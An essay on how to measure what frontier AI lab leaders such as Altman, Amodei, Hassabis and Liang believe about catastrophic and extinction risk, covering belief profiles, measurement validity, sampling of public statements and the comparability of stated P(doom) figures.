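# How to measure what frontier AI lab leaders believe about catastrophic risk

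## What it means to measure a leader's belief about AI catastrophe

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. Five such labs dominate the argument about AI catastrophe. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes Claude. Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind, Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, which owns Facebook, and Elon Musk controls xAI, which newspapers now also call SpaceXAI. All five count as leaders here because each has authority over a lab's research direction, budget or releases. Founders and chief scientists can count too.

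Some lab leaders have said that the technology they are building could end in disaster. Altman has called superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in almost every field, "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Musk has described AI as "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes both remarks as evidence that company leaders understand the danger. They may well understand it, but what leaders say can differ from what they believe, and outsiders have only their words, signatures and actions to go on. Measuring a leader's belief means inferring it from that evidence.

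Interest in the question rose sharply in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, an esoteric debate then became a gut-level question for lawmakers, investors and the general public. Researchers were also interested because they want to compare what companies say with what they do. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of public statements by the world's 1,000 largest companies, treats acknowledgement of a risk as a major way for outsiders to judge a company's practice. It estimated that 62% of those companies acknowledged no AI risk. Such silence is hard to interpret, since it could mean that a company has no worries or that its lawyers advised against publishing any.

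Lawmakers need to know whether a lab would still support regulation if a rule went against its interests. On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council questioned staff from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta while it weighed bills on disclosure and outside approval of AI systems, as The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks* describes. Investors face a similar problem with company filings, where a warning may be management's real view or a lawyer's precaution. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined the AI risks that US companies disclose in their annual reports. Employees may have the most at stake personally. Some were urging top executives to pause development, according to The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, and it matters to them whether those executives already agree in private.

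### What a leader might fear

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of a civilisation. Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. Extinction is the narrower event, so a consistent leader's figure for it can't be higher than their figure for catastrophe over the same period, and could be much lower. Public discussion conflates the two. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, spoke of human extinction within a decade, while Amodei's best-known estimate concerns something going wrong "on the scale of human civilization", with no date.

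Legislation can set a far lower threshold for catastrophe. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, a hostile opinion piece, reports that a draft bill backed by Anthropic would allow a model to be blocked at a threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage. Endorsing a law against "catastrophic" harm in that sense doesn't reveal what a leader believes about extinction.

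The causes differ as well. Misalignment means an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend, up to humans losing control of it. Misuse means people deliberately using AI to do harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Power concentration means a person, company or state using AI to gain control that others cannot check. Altman distinguished loss of control from power concentration in a post quoted in Business Today's *AI doomsday fears return*, writing that humanity could "lose control of the future to AI" or that whoever commands the AI could end up with too much power.

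It matters which catastrophe a leader has in mind, because reducing one risk can increase another. An AI that perfectly obeys its owner removes the danger of misalignment but makes it easier to seize power. Someone who mainly fears misuse will want to restrict access to the strongest models, while someone who mainly fears power concentration may want access to be widespread. People usually state their P(doom), the probability that AI leads to catastrophe, without specifying the event, the period or the conditions, so the figure doesn't show which of these risks they mean.

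### Belief, statement and policy

A leader's belief about AI catastrophe can differ from their statements (what they say to a particular audience on a particular day) and from their policy positions (what they want governments or companies to do). People often infer one of these from another, but the inference can fail in either direction.

A leader who keeps building may think the risk of catastrophe is high or low. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes a collective action problem in which each lab might prefer that everyone slow down but see little use in slowing down alone, since its rivals would carry on. Altman told employees that OpenAI was willing to decelerate alongside rival labs, according to two people at the meeting cited by The Straits Times. That would be a joint slowdown, so being willing to join it is consistent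 with continuing to build while rivals do. The decision to keep building may still be evidence of how a leader weighs the danger against losing the race.

A leader's support for strict rules is weak evidence of how likely they think catastrophe is. At the New York hearing, OpenAI's witness, Morgan Dwyer, said it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of those levels was acceptable. The Indian Express reports this as a statement of commitment to safety. Anyone who holds that view will back the same rules at 1% as at 20%, so their support for those rules cannot show where in that range their estimate falls. A leader might also favour licensing because it would burden smaller competitors. Policy preferences should be recorded, but in a separate column from beliefs about risk.

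### The belief profile

A belief profile records a leader's views on several dimensions, each with a range and a date, to capture the differences described so far, which a single number or label cannot. It seems to need at least six dimensions: how likely the leader thinks the harm is (probability), how bad it would be (severity), when it might come (timing), how it would come about (cause), whether research, regulation or anything else could prevent it (solvability), and how firmly the leader holds these views (confidence).

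A probability alone is not enough to measure a leader's belief. Two hypothetical leaders, Ames and Brandt, both tell an interviewer that there is a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100.

Ames is certain that superhuman AI will arrive this century and thinks it 90% likely by 2035. She regards controlling it as a hard engineering problem that the labs will probably solve, and puts the chance that they fail at 20%. Brandt thinks current methods are close to a dead end, and gives superhuman AI a 25% chance of arriving this century and a 5% chance by 2035. But he doubts that people could ever control it, and puts the chance of failure at 80%. If the chance of failure does not depend on the arrival date, and failure leads immediately to catastrophe, each leader's probability of catastrophe by a given date is the chance of arrival by then multiplied by the chance of failure.

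| | Ames | Brandt |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI arrives by 2100 | 100% | 25% |
| Control fails, if it arrives | 20% | 80% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 1.00 × 0.20 = 20% | 0.25 × 0.80 = 20% |
| Superhuman AI arrives by 2035 | 90% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2035 | 0.90 × 0.20 = 18% | 0.05 × 0.80 = 4% |

Ames has reason to spend heavily on safety research this year and might welcome a short delay to let it catch up. Brandt sees no hurry and expects the research to achieve little, and his view leans towards never building the AI. A dataset that recorded only P(doom) would have identical entries for both.

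Confidence is the easiest dimension to overlook. Axios notes that inside a lab, a 10% figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. One engineer may give 10% after working through the failure modes, while another picks it because 0% and 50% both felt wrong. Low figures are ambiguous too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) set out to explain why the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy estimates 99% while Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the probability effectively zero. The survey asked experts how convincing they found specific accounts of how AI could cause disaster, and those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. A near-zero estimate may mean that someone has considered the arguments and rejected them, as LeCun plainly has, or just that they have never thought about the question.

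Real statements fill few of the cells. Altman's sentence about superintelligence gives the severity and perhaps hints at the cause, but it gives no probability, date, or view on whether the problem can be solved. Those cells should stay empty until he addresses those points, rather than be filled with what people who talk like him usually think.

### Validity and reliability

An indicator is an observable item, such as a quote, a signature or an action, that serves as evidence of the underlying belief. Political scientists have worked for decades on how to use indicators to measure concepts that nobody can observe directly, especially democracy. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) divides this process into four levels, which apply fairly easily to lab leaders' beliefs.

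Adcock and Collier divide measurement into four levels. The top level is the background concept, the loose cluster of meanings that people attach to a phrase like "takes AI risk seriously". The second is the systematised concept, the explicit definition that a particular researcher adopts, such as "the probability the leader assigns to human extinction from misaligned AI before 2040". The third is the indicators, including the procedure for scoring them. A codebook, the written rules by which coders assign categories or scores to statements, belongs at this level. The bottom level is the scores for each leader. A measurement is valid when the scores meaningfully capture the ideas in the systematised concept. If two analysts disagree about whether "risk" should include mass unemployment, better coding will not settle the dispute, because they disagree about the concept.

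Reliability, a separate matter, is whether a second coder would reach the same answer given the same statement and codebook. Suppose a researcher measures concern by counting how often a leader says "extinction" in interviews. Any two coders will agree almost perfectly on the count, but it could still be a poor measure of belief because it might track how often journalists raise the subject.

Some threats to validity arise before anyone scores a quote. Adcock and Collier describe scholars who defined democracy as including universal suffrage and then scored countries on male suffrage alone. A study of lab leaders would repeat the mistake if it defined catastrophe to include power concentration and then searched transcripts only for "extinction" and "loss of control". The reverse error is to measure something outside the concept. Critics of one democracy index objected that it gave countries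 higher scores when parties other than the largest won more votes, which reflects the party system more than democracy. Scoring a leader's call for licensing as a sign of fear would likewise mix commercial interest into a measure of belief.

Researchers can also check whether several indicators of the same belief agree, which methodologists call convergent validation. But Adcock and Collier warn that indicators can correlate because they share a bias. They cite work which found that one widely used set of democracy ratings gave higher scores to Catholic countries and traditional monarchies. A lab leader's interviews, essays and conference talks are all public performances, quite possibly prepared with the same advisers, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks. A private message or a decision that required personal sacrifice, from the same month, would add more evidence than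 another interview.

### Reading leaders from a distance

Scholars of foreign policy have long studied leaders who won't take a psychological test. Their best-developed tool is operational code analysis, which assumes that a political actor's beliefs about the world "are present in their public speech", as Dyson (2017) put it in a study that used the method on Vladimir Putin. The political scientist Alexander George set out the method's standard questions in 1969. Some cover whether the leader sees politics as basically hostile, whether they think anyone can predict it, and how much they think one person can control. Others cover how the leader thinks one should act in politics, including how to handle risk and timing.

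Walker, Schafer and Young (1999), in *Presidential Operational Codes and Foreign Policy Conflicts in the Post-Cold War World*, turned those questions into numerical measures. They sampled 12 speeches by George H. W. Bush and 8 by Bill Clinton, each at least 1,500 words long. For every verb, coders noted whether the speaker was describing himself and his side or somebody else, and whether the action was cooperative or hostile. They also scored verbs that take an object from −3 for punishing to +3 for rewarding, with threats at −2 and promises at +2. If a speech attributes 10 cooperative and 30 hostile actions to other people, the index for their behavior is (10 − 30) ÷ 40 = −0.5, which means the speaker portrays the world as fairly hostile. Coders trained for about six hours, until they agreed on 90% of judgements. Both presidents' scores were largely stable over time.

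The 90% figure concerns reliability. On validity, Walker and colleagues acknowledge that a speech mixes the president's beliefs with the expectations of others in the political process, and that they did not try to separate the two. They concluded that they had in effect measured the administration. A polished essay under a chief executive's name calls for the same caution, since it may be better evidence of the company's position than of the executive's own.

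The wider literature has identified where the problem lies but has not solved it. *Issues in assessing psychological characteristics at a distance* (Schafer, 2000) lists the connection between leaders and advisers, the relative value of public and private rhetoric, and the difference between spontaneous and prepared material. *Assessing Psychological Characteristics at a Distance* (Walker, 2000) concludes from the same set of studies that differences in source and context clearly matter. For AI, the practical lesson is to record with every quote who was listening and whether the leader was reading from a text.

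Historians eventually get access to archives. Katagiri and Min used more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63 to compare actions, public statements and private statements as signals. Actions shaped White House officials' perceptions more than any diplomatic communication did, and private messages were more precise than public ones. This is evidence of what persuaded officials, not necessarily of what was true. Still, it suggests that a collection of only public quotes omits the kinds of evidence that officials experienced in judging other leaders found most useful.

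### Exaggeration and reassurance

Listeners tend to have one of two opposite suspicions about a lab leader's remarks on catastrophe, and a measurement that cannot test both is of little use.

One theory is that leaders exaggerate the danger to advertise their products. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies seeking enormous valuations need to sell enormously powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a product that could wipe out civilisation. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, suspects instead that the firms invoke extinction to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects every version of the theory, partly because Amodei was discussing the risk in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. *Examining Popular Arguments Against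 AI Existential Risk* (2025) adds that the strategy would be risky, since frightened voters and policymakers would probably produce more regulation.

Serazio allows that the warnings may work as a sales pitch "intentional or not". A leader could therefore be sincere and still benefit, so proof that a warning helps sales would not be evidence that the leader doesn't believe it. The narrower claim worth testing is that the leader describes the danger as greater than he or she believes it is.

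Leaders may instead understate the danger to reassure customers, regulators and future shareholders. After Coxon resigned, an Anthropic employee wrote in an internal chat that Coxon's view was "what we've all been saying" and was "just public-facing now", The Straits Times reports. The chat messages came from staff, so they are weak evidence about what any chief executive thought. Business Today also describes leaders as very cautious in public until recently. Flat denials need testing too. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang called the worries "made up", but he also has a commercial interest, because his company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI developers use.

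Either suspicion, if correct, describes a bias, meaning an error that runs in a consistent direction. Random errors by coders tend to cancel out as quotes accumulate, but more interviews with the same slant would only make the wrong answer look more precise. The same leader might do both, exaggerating the power of future systems to investors and understating the hazards of the current product to customers. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by comparing statements a leader made when they had different things to gain. If leaders exaggerate to sell, their warnings should be stronger in front of investors than in private, and should have become stronger once there was a product. If they understate to reassure, their warnings should be stronger in private.

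## Choosing the leaders and collecting their statements

A test of whether leaders exaggerate or reassure is only as reliable as the collection of statements it uses. If the collector searched for warnings, leaders will seem frightened, and no later correction can restore the remarks that were left out. The best protection is to choose the labs, dates and people, and record those choices, before reading any quotes.

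### Labs, dates and people

The study needs a written rule for which labs to include. One option is to include every company that, in the year before the study begins, released a model within a stated distance of the best score on a named capability index. Without a rule, researchers can end up including people because they are quotable. Jensen Huang has made quotable dismissals of the risk, for example, but Nvidia is chiefly a supplier of chips, and adding him for his views would mean choosing the sample based on the beliefs the study is supposed to measure.

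The list should stay fixed for the whole period, because a lab's standing can change within months. In August 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Google DeepMind was no longer a leading lab. By November, Google was back on top of the AI rankings, according to Morris in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, an Arabic version of a Financial Times interview with the lab's new head. Dropping Google when it fell behind would have left out its leaders' statements from that autumn.

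A study's end date can reverse its finding. In October 2023 Dario Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%. In November 2024 he told an interviewer, "the last thing we wanna do is slow down". Both remarks appear in *A Compilation of Tech Executives' Statements on AI Existential Risk*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely. In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for a more measured pace of development (Rai, *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*). A study ending in 2024 would show him retreating from his warnings, but extending it to 2026 would show him returning to them. Either end date is defensible if the researcher chose it before seeing how his statements changed.

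The rule for who counts as a leader should depend on authority over the lab, since job titles are only a rough guide to it. Demis Hassabis ran Google DeepMind until 5 August 2026, when *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced a reshuffle. Hassabis became chair of the lab and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over operations, including the Gemini models, according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). The simplest treatment is to count Hassabis in full up to that date and Kavukcuoglu from then on. Hassabis's later remarks can stay in the dataset under his new role, so that anyone can rerun the results without them. Press reports are unreliable about this change. Rai still calls Hassabis DeepMind's chief executive at a summit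 in October, and ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* wrongly says that he resigned from Google.

A lab's most visible person may have no such authority. At DeepSeek, the Chinese lab founded by Liang Wenfeng, senior researcher Chen Deli has become the public face, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by Digital Today. Chen warned at a state-backed event that most jobs could ultimately disappear to automation. His remarks are evidence of what DeepSeek is willing to say in public, but they don't establish what Liang believes. Liang is still chief executive, and his recorded stake in the company has risen from 1% to 34%.

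### Which remarks to sample

The researcher then has to choose a unit, the stretch of speech that gets one row and one score. For an interview, the best unit is usually a complete answer, stored with its question. For an essay or a speech, a paragraph will do. In February 2023, for example, a CBS interviewer asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, whether AI going wrong in a way that was "lights out for humanity" was a real concern. In the transcript Lovely gives, Nadella replied that runaway AI would be "a real problem" if it happened, that the answer was to make sure it never ran away, and that people should start with uses where humans are unquestionably in charge. Splitting this reply into sentences would produce one row expressing worry and several calmer ones, as if he had spoken on separate occasions. A single score for the whole interview would mix the reply with everything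 else he discussed.

Collecting every public statement takes a lot of work and gives the most weight to whoever talks most. Altman speaks in public often and Liang hardly ever, so pooled results would mostly describe Altman.

The researcher can correct for this by sampling a fixed number of answers per leader per year, say twelve. The researcher lists every appearance in the period, including those where nobody mentioned risk, numbers the answers about AI's future, and selects from them at random. If a leader gave only three such answers, the dataset should include those three and record the shortfall.

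Using only answers to the same question gives the cleanest comparison. Four months after the CBS interview, WIRED asked Nadella whether he agreed with Altman that superintelligence would arrive. He said he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches human abilities across the board. CBS had asked about disaster and WIRED about arrival, so the difference between his two replies may not reflect a change of mind. The drawback is that few leaders are ever asked identical questions, and interviewers are probably more likely to ask for a P(doom) from someone already known to worry. For most purposes the random draw seems the better main sample, with same-question answers marked for separate comparison.

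Searching the news for a leader's name plus "extinction", instead of working from a list of appearances, can make the leader seem more alarmed than their answers as a whole suggest. Suppose a leader gives 40 answers about AI's future in a year, of which 6 (15%) are alarming. The search finds 5 of those 6, because reporters used the word when writing them up, but only 2 of the other 34. Of the 7 answers the researcher collects, 5 (71%) are alarming, which is almost five times the true share. Reading those 7 answers more carefully will not correct the error.

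The word "extinction" is also a poor guide to what leaders say. None of the executives Lovely quotes uses it in the quoted passages. Altman comes closest when he says, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." The warnings use other language, such as "lights out" or losing control. Searching by leader's name and type of appearance, then reading every answer about AI's future, avoids both problems.

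Existing lists of warnings have the same bias. Rai's roundup of what technology leaders fear includes Hassabis's warning in Dublin that major security incidents could come as early as 2027. It leaves out his remark from the same month that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", which The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* relays from a Wall Street Journal profile. The two statements are compatible, but a belief profile based only on the roundup would omit his doubts about regulation as a remedy.

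### What to record, and why to trace it

Each row should include the speaker, their role on that day, the date, the audience, the format, the question if there was one, the exact words and a link to the full recording or transcript. An answer can be meaningless without the question. In January 2023, Altman said "Lights out for all of us" when someone asked for his worst-case scenario. Without the question, his reply reads like a forecast, but it doesn't show how likely he thought that outcome was.

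Each statement's date should be the day the leader spoke. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* dates a long meeting between Liang and investors to 20 May 2026. Two days later, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that he had told investors research would come before commercialisation. In July, after a transcript leaked, The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reported what was probably the same remark as if it were new. A dataset that used publication dates would show Liang making the point twice, two months apart.

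People drop words when they copy quotes. For example, two collections preserve different parts of a sentence that Altman spoke in 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, quotes him as saying that AI will "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world". Lovely's version leaves out the hedge "sort of" but keeps the ending, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies", which sounds like a joke. A coder needs both the hedge and the ending, and would also want to hear whether the audience laughed.

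Quoting a leader out of context can misrepresent their position. Lovely quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying in April 2024 that nothing the field would be working on in the next year was "in the ballpark" of existential risks. The Future of Life Institute quotes him from a podcast that year saying he stays up at night worrying about an untrustworthy actor having very strong AI. The first quote makes him look dismissive and the second makes him look worried, but he was talking about different dangers and different periods.

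Editing can obscure a leader's meaning even when it leaves the words intact. When Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was asked about the downsides of AI on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in April 2023, he said the danger was that "humanity loses control of the technology it's developing". The presenter's voice-over then said this meant control over disinformation and fake images. Pichai may have gone on to say that himself, or the programme may have narrowed a much broader fear. The entry for the cause he had in mind should stay blank until someone checks the unedited recording.

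Paraphrase is worse, because reports of the same remark can give different reasons for it. In the Financial Times interview, published on 30 November 2026, Kavukcuoglu said that Google would keep human oversight of AI systems that help to improve themselves. Morris says the reason is fear of losing control of a runaway superintelligence. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) mentions concerns about losing control as systems become more capable. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* says only that oversight matters more as risks increase. None of the three quotes his words on this point, and a coder could reasonably score Morris's version as fear of misalignment and Mint's as no particular fear.

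News outlets retelling the same source can disagree even on simple facts. Hassabis has proposed testing whether an AI with only the knowledge of Einstein's day could repeat Einstein's discoveries. Two outlets retell the same Wall Street Journal profile but give different dates for this test. The Free Press Journal dates the knowledge to 1911 and the discovery to 1915, while Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) gives 1901 and 1905.

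Syndication duplicates remarks as well as distorting them. Business Recorder and GDN Online carry the same Reuters profile of Liang word for word, so a search returns it twice. Suppose a leader makes three calm remarks, each reported by one outlet, and one alarming remark reported by ten. The researcher finds 13 articles, of which 10 (77%) are alarming, although only one of the four remarks was.

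Duplicates also make results look more precise than they are. If every remark appeared ten times, the sample would look ten times larger than it was, and the standard error, which measures how far an average might be off by chance, would be about a third (1 ÷ √10) of its proper size. The solution is to give each remark one identifier, based on speaker, event and date, and file every article that reports it under that identifier as a copy.

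### Lovely's compilation as a starting point

Lovely's collection grew out of his essay *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* He focused on large technology companies because he thought the press had underreported their executives' views, and he asked readers to send in anything he had missed. The collection has sections on Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, but none on Google DeepMind, xAI or any Chinese lab. Its newest entries date from December 2024.

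Lovely's collection is useful because he often prints the question with the answer and includes dismissals, such as Jeff Bezos calling the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". A few entries are hearsay and need marking as such, including the claim that Google's co-founder Larry Page privately thinks AI could kill everyone and doesn't mind.

The main weakness is that Lovely picked some of the later entries because they agreed with his argument. He wrote in a comment that he had added statements by Amodei and Altman that "further support my argument that people tone down the x-risk stuff" as their companies grow. He may be right, but his compilation cannot serve as a test of that argument. It is best treated as a list of leads to trace, as is Wikipedia's table of P(doom) values. AI Impacts, a research group, makes tracing easier in its own collection, where a quote from the 2018 testimony of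 OpenAI's Greg Brockman has links to both video and transcript.

### Silence is missing data

Liang gave two interviews to the Chinese outlet Waves, in 2023 and 2024, and has otherwise mostly stayed out of public view. According to a Reuters report carried by Dawn in February 2025, Beijing had instructed DeepSeek not to engage with the media without approval. The report relies on one unnamed person familiar with official thinking, but that is enough reason not to score his silence as lack of concern. A former employer called him "low-key and introverted", so he may also just dislike publicity.

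A coder also can't assume that every Chinese leader is unable to speak freely. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* describes founders of the labs Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and Moonshot speaking at a Beijing summit in January. The Future of Life Institute lists Zhipu's chief executive as a signatory of its call for a ban on superintelligence.

The leaked record of Liang's investor meeting is the nearest thing to a private statement. ChinaTalk notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in four hours, and suggests that he may be less worried about the consequences of the race. This is weak evidence, partly because Bloomberg had not verified the transcript, as Fan and Li (2026) report in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. ChinaTalk also says the investors asked most often about training on Chinese chips. Liang might have raised the dangers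 himself if he were very frightened, but a founder is unlikely to do that in a fundraising pitch.

The problem also arises outside China. Lovely found no public statement on existential risk from Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who has become more active in the company's AI work, according to Mint.

A dataset should distinguish between leaders nobody asked, leaders who declined to answer and leaders whose remarks nobody has found. It should also show how much these gaps could change the results. For example, if 6 of 10 leaders express concern, 2 dismiss it and 2 are silent, counting the silent leaders as unconcerned gives 6 ÷ 10 = 60%. Leaving them out gives 6 ÷ 8 = 75%, which assumes they resemble the others. Researchers should report a range, from 60% if neither silent leader is concerned to 80% if both are.

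### A sample evidence register

In these six rows, "untraced" means that the entry still needs checking against the original recording or transcript.

| Speaker and role at the time | Date spoken | Format and audience | Question | Words or content | Source and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet | By April 2023 (broadcast) | Edited television interview, general public | What are the downsides? | "humanity loses control of the technology it's developing" | Lovely; untraced; voice-over narrows the meaning |
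| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | October 2023 | Podcast | His chance of doom | "somewhere between 10 to 25%", covering accidents, misuse and conflict | Lovely; untraced |
| Dario Amodei, same role | November 2024 | Interview | His P(doom) "these days" | Declined to give a figure: "I never liked those words" | Lovely; untraced |
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | December 2024 | Fox News interview, general public | What if the tool decides to take over? | "I think we know how to deal with that", given a level playing field | Lovely; untraced |
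| Liang Wenfeng, founder and chief executive of DeepSeek | 20 May 2026 | Private investor meeting, leaked | None known on risk | Missing: subject not raised | ChinaTalk; date from OODA Loop; authenticity unverified |
| Koray Kavukcuoglu, head of Google DeepMind | By 30 November 2026 (publication) | Newspaper interview, business readers | Unknown | Paraphrase only: Google will keep human oversight | Morris, Mathur and Mint, counted as one remark; untraced |

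## Turning stated extinction probabilities into comparable data

The only number in the register above is Amodei's 10% to 25%. Journalists often list several people's numbers side by side. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), for example, lists Amodei's alongside 99.99% for Yampolskiy and around 20% for Musk. These people were answering different questions, so a dataset that copies only the percentages will rank them partly by which question each was asked.

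### What a P(doom) figure leaves open

A coder needs to know which event, period and condition each probability refers to, and whether it is the speaker's own view or one adjusted for what other people think.

A person's estimate can more than double depending on which outcome they are asked about. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026 according to Axios, gave two estimates in 2023 for the ten years after someone builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He put the chance that most humans die at 20%, and the chance that humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" at 46%. Both figures appear in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of superintelligence. Either figure could be reported as Christiano's P(doom). Even the 20% figure isn't an estimate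 of extinction, because it includes outcomes in which some people survive.

The period an estimate covers matters just as much. In 2011 an interviewer asked Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, about the chance of human extinction from AI. Legg replied that humans will probably go extinct eventually and that technology will likely play a part. He put the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%."

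Deadlines also change in retelling. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes what the Anthropic researcher Hubinger wrote about the chance of AI killing all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) shortened the deadline to the next football World Cup, less than four years away. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% risk over ten years is only about 4% over the first four (1 − 0.9^0.4 ≈ 0.04), so the newspaper's version more than doubles the risk his estimate implies for that period.

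Many figures depend on a condition that is dropped when they are repeated. Legg was asked about "badly done AI", so his 5% to 50% assumes that developers get it wrong. If he thought there was an even chance of that, and no danger otherwise, his overall figure would have been 2.5% to 25%. Figures also depend on unstated assumptions about how society will respond. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that one person may give a high figure because they think the world can't prevent catastrophe, and another because they think it can but won't. Only the second person has much reason to campaign for new laws.

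Finally, a figure may reflect other people's opinions. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and left Google in 2023, said in 2024 that his own estimate of the risk was above 50%. He said he didn't usually mention it because other people thought the risk was lower, and that 10% to 20% was plausible after accounting for the views of everyone he knew. Press reports usually quote only the 10% to 20%.

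Both of Hinton's figures are sincere, and a dataset should keep them in separate columns. The adjusted figure is probably a better guide to what he would do, because it is what he concludes after considering other people's views. The unadjusted figure is better for counting how many people have reached an alarming view by their own reasoning. Suppose three leaders privately arrive at 5%, 20% and 50%, compare notes, and each adopt the average. All three will then report 25%, and an analyst would see a consensus even though their independent estimates differed widely.

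### Amodei in 2023 and 2025

Amodei has put a number on the risk from AI at least three times. At a conference in July 2023, he was asked whether he was an optimist or a pessimist. He guessed that things would go really well but saw a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong", Oreskovic (2023) reported in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*. That October, he gave a 10% to 25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe. In September 2025, Axios' chief executive, Jim VandeHei, asked him on stage for his P(doom). According to Axios' *Amodei on AI*, Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well".

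These are all probabilities of something broader than extinction. A war or an engineered pandemic could be catastrophic on the scale of civilisation and still leave billions of people alive. "Really, really badly" has no threshold and could include a permanent dictatorship. Amodei's figures therefore give only an upper limit on the probability he assigns to extinction, which could be 20% or 1%.

Reporters have supplied the missing event themselves. Axios defines P(doom) as the probability that AI "destroys humanity". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* calls the outcome a "society-ending disaster". *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (Royle, 2026) adds in brackets that the future in question means "our existence". Coders working from these articles would record different events for the same sentence.

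The change from "10% to 25%" to "25%" also doesn't show that Amodei's estimate rose, because 25% was already within the earlier range and the 2025 wording seems to cover more outcomes. Suppose that in both years he saw a 15% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation and a further 10% chance of a future that was terrible in some lesser way. He could truthfully answer 15% to the first question and 25% to the second without having changed his mind. If by 2025 he thought the chances were 12% and 13%, he would still have said 25%, even though he thought the worse outcome had become less likely.

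His 2025 figures also add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a future that goes only fairly well. That suggests he was roughly dividing all outcomes into two groups for a live audience, without a defined event in mind. The dataset should record these statements in separate rows and not treat them as a trend. They do support the claim that Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of some terrible outcome between one in ten and one in four.

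### The other leaders' figures

The table below records what each person said, or what secondary sources report they said. "None" means the sources give no period or condition.

| Speaker and role at the time | Range | Event | Period | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | None | None | October 2023 |
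| Dario Amodei, same role | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None | September 2025 |
| Elon Musk, controlling owner of xAI | 10–30%, secondhand | AI destroys humanity | None | None | March 2024 |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | 5–50% | Human extinction | Within a year of roughly human-level AI | AI is "badly done" | 2011 |
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | Above 0% | Unclear | None | None | October 2025 |
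| Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind | Above 0% | Unclear | None | None | February 2024 |
| Lila Ibrahim, chief AI readiness officer of Google DeepMind | Above 0% | Human extinction | None | None | August 2026 |
| Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist of Meta | Below 0.01%, doubtful | AI wipes out humanity | None | None | April 2024 |
| Evan Hubinger, researcher at Anthropic | Above 10% | Death of all humans | Within a decade | None | September 2026 |

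Musk's range is wide because the sources report different figures. Wikipedia's *P(doom)* gives about 10% to 30%, while Axios gives "around 20%" in one article and "as high as 20%" in another. The two Axios figures aren't equivalent, because "around" describes the centre of an estimate and "as high as" describes its upper limit. The widest range is the safest to use until someone traces his original words.

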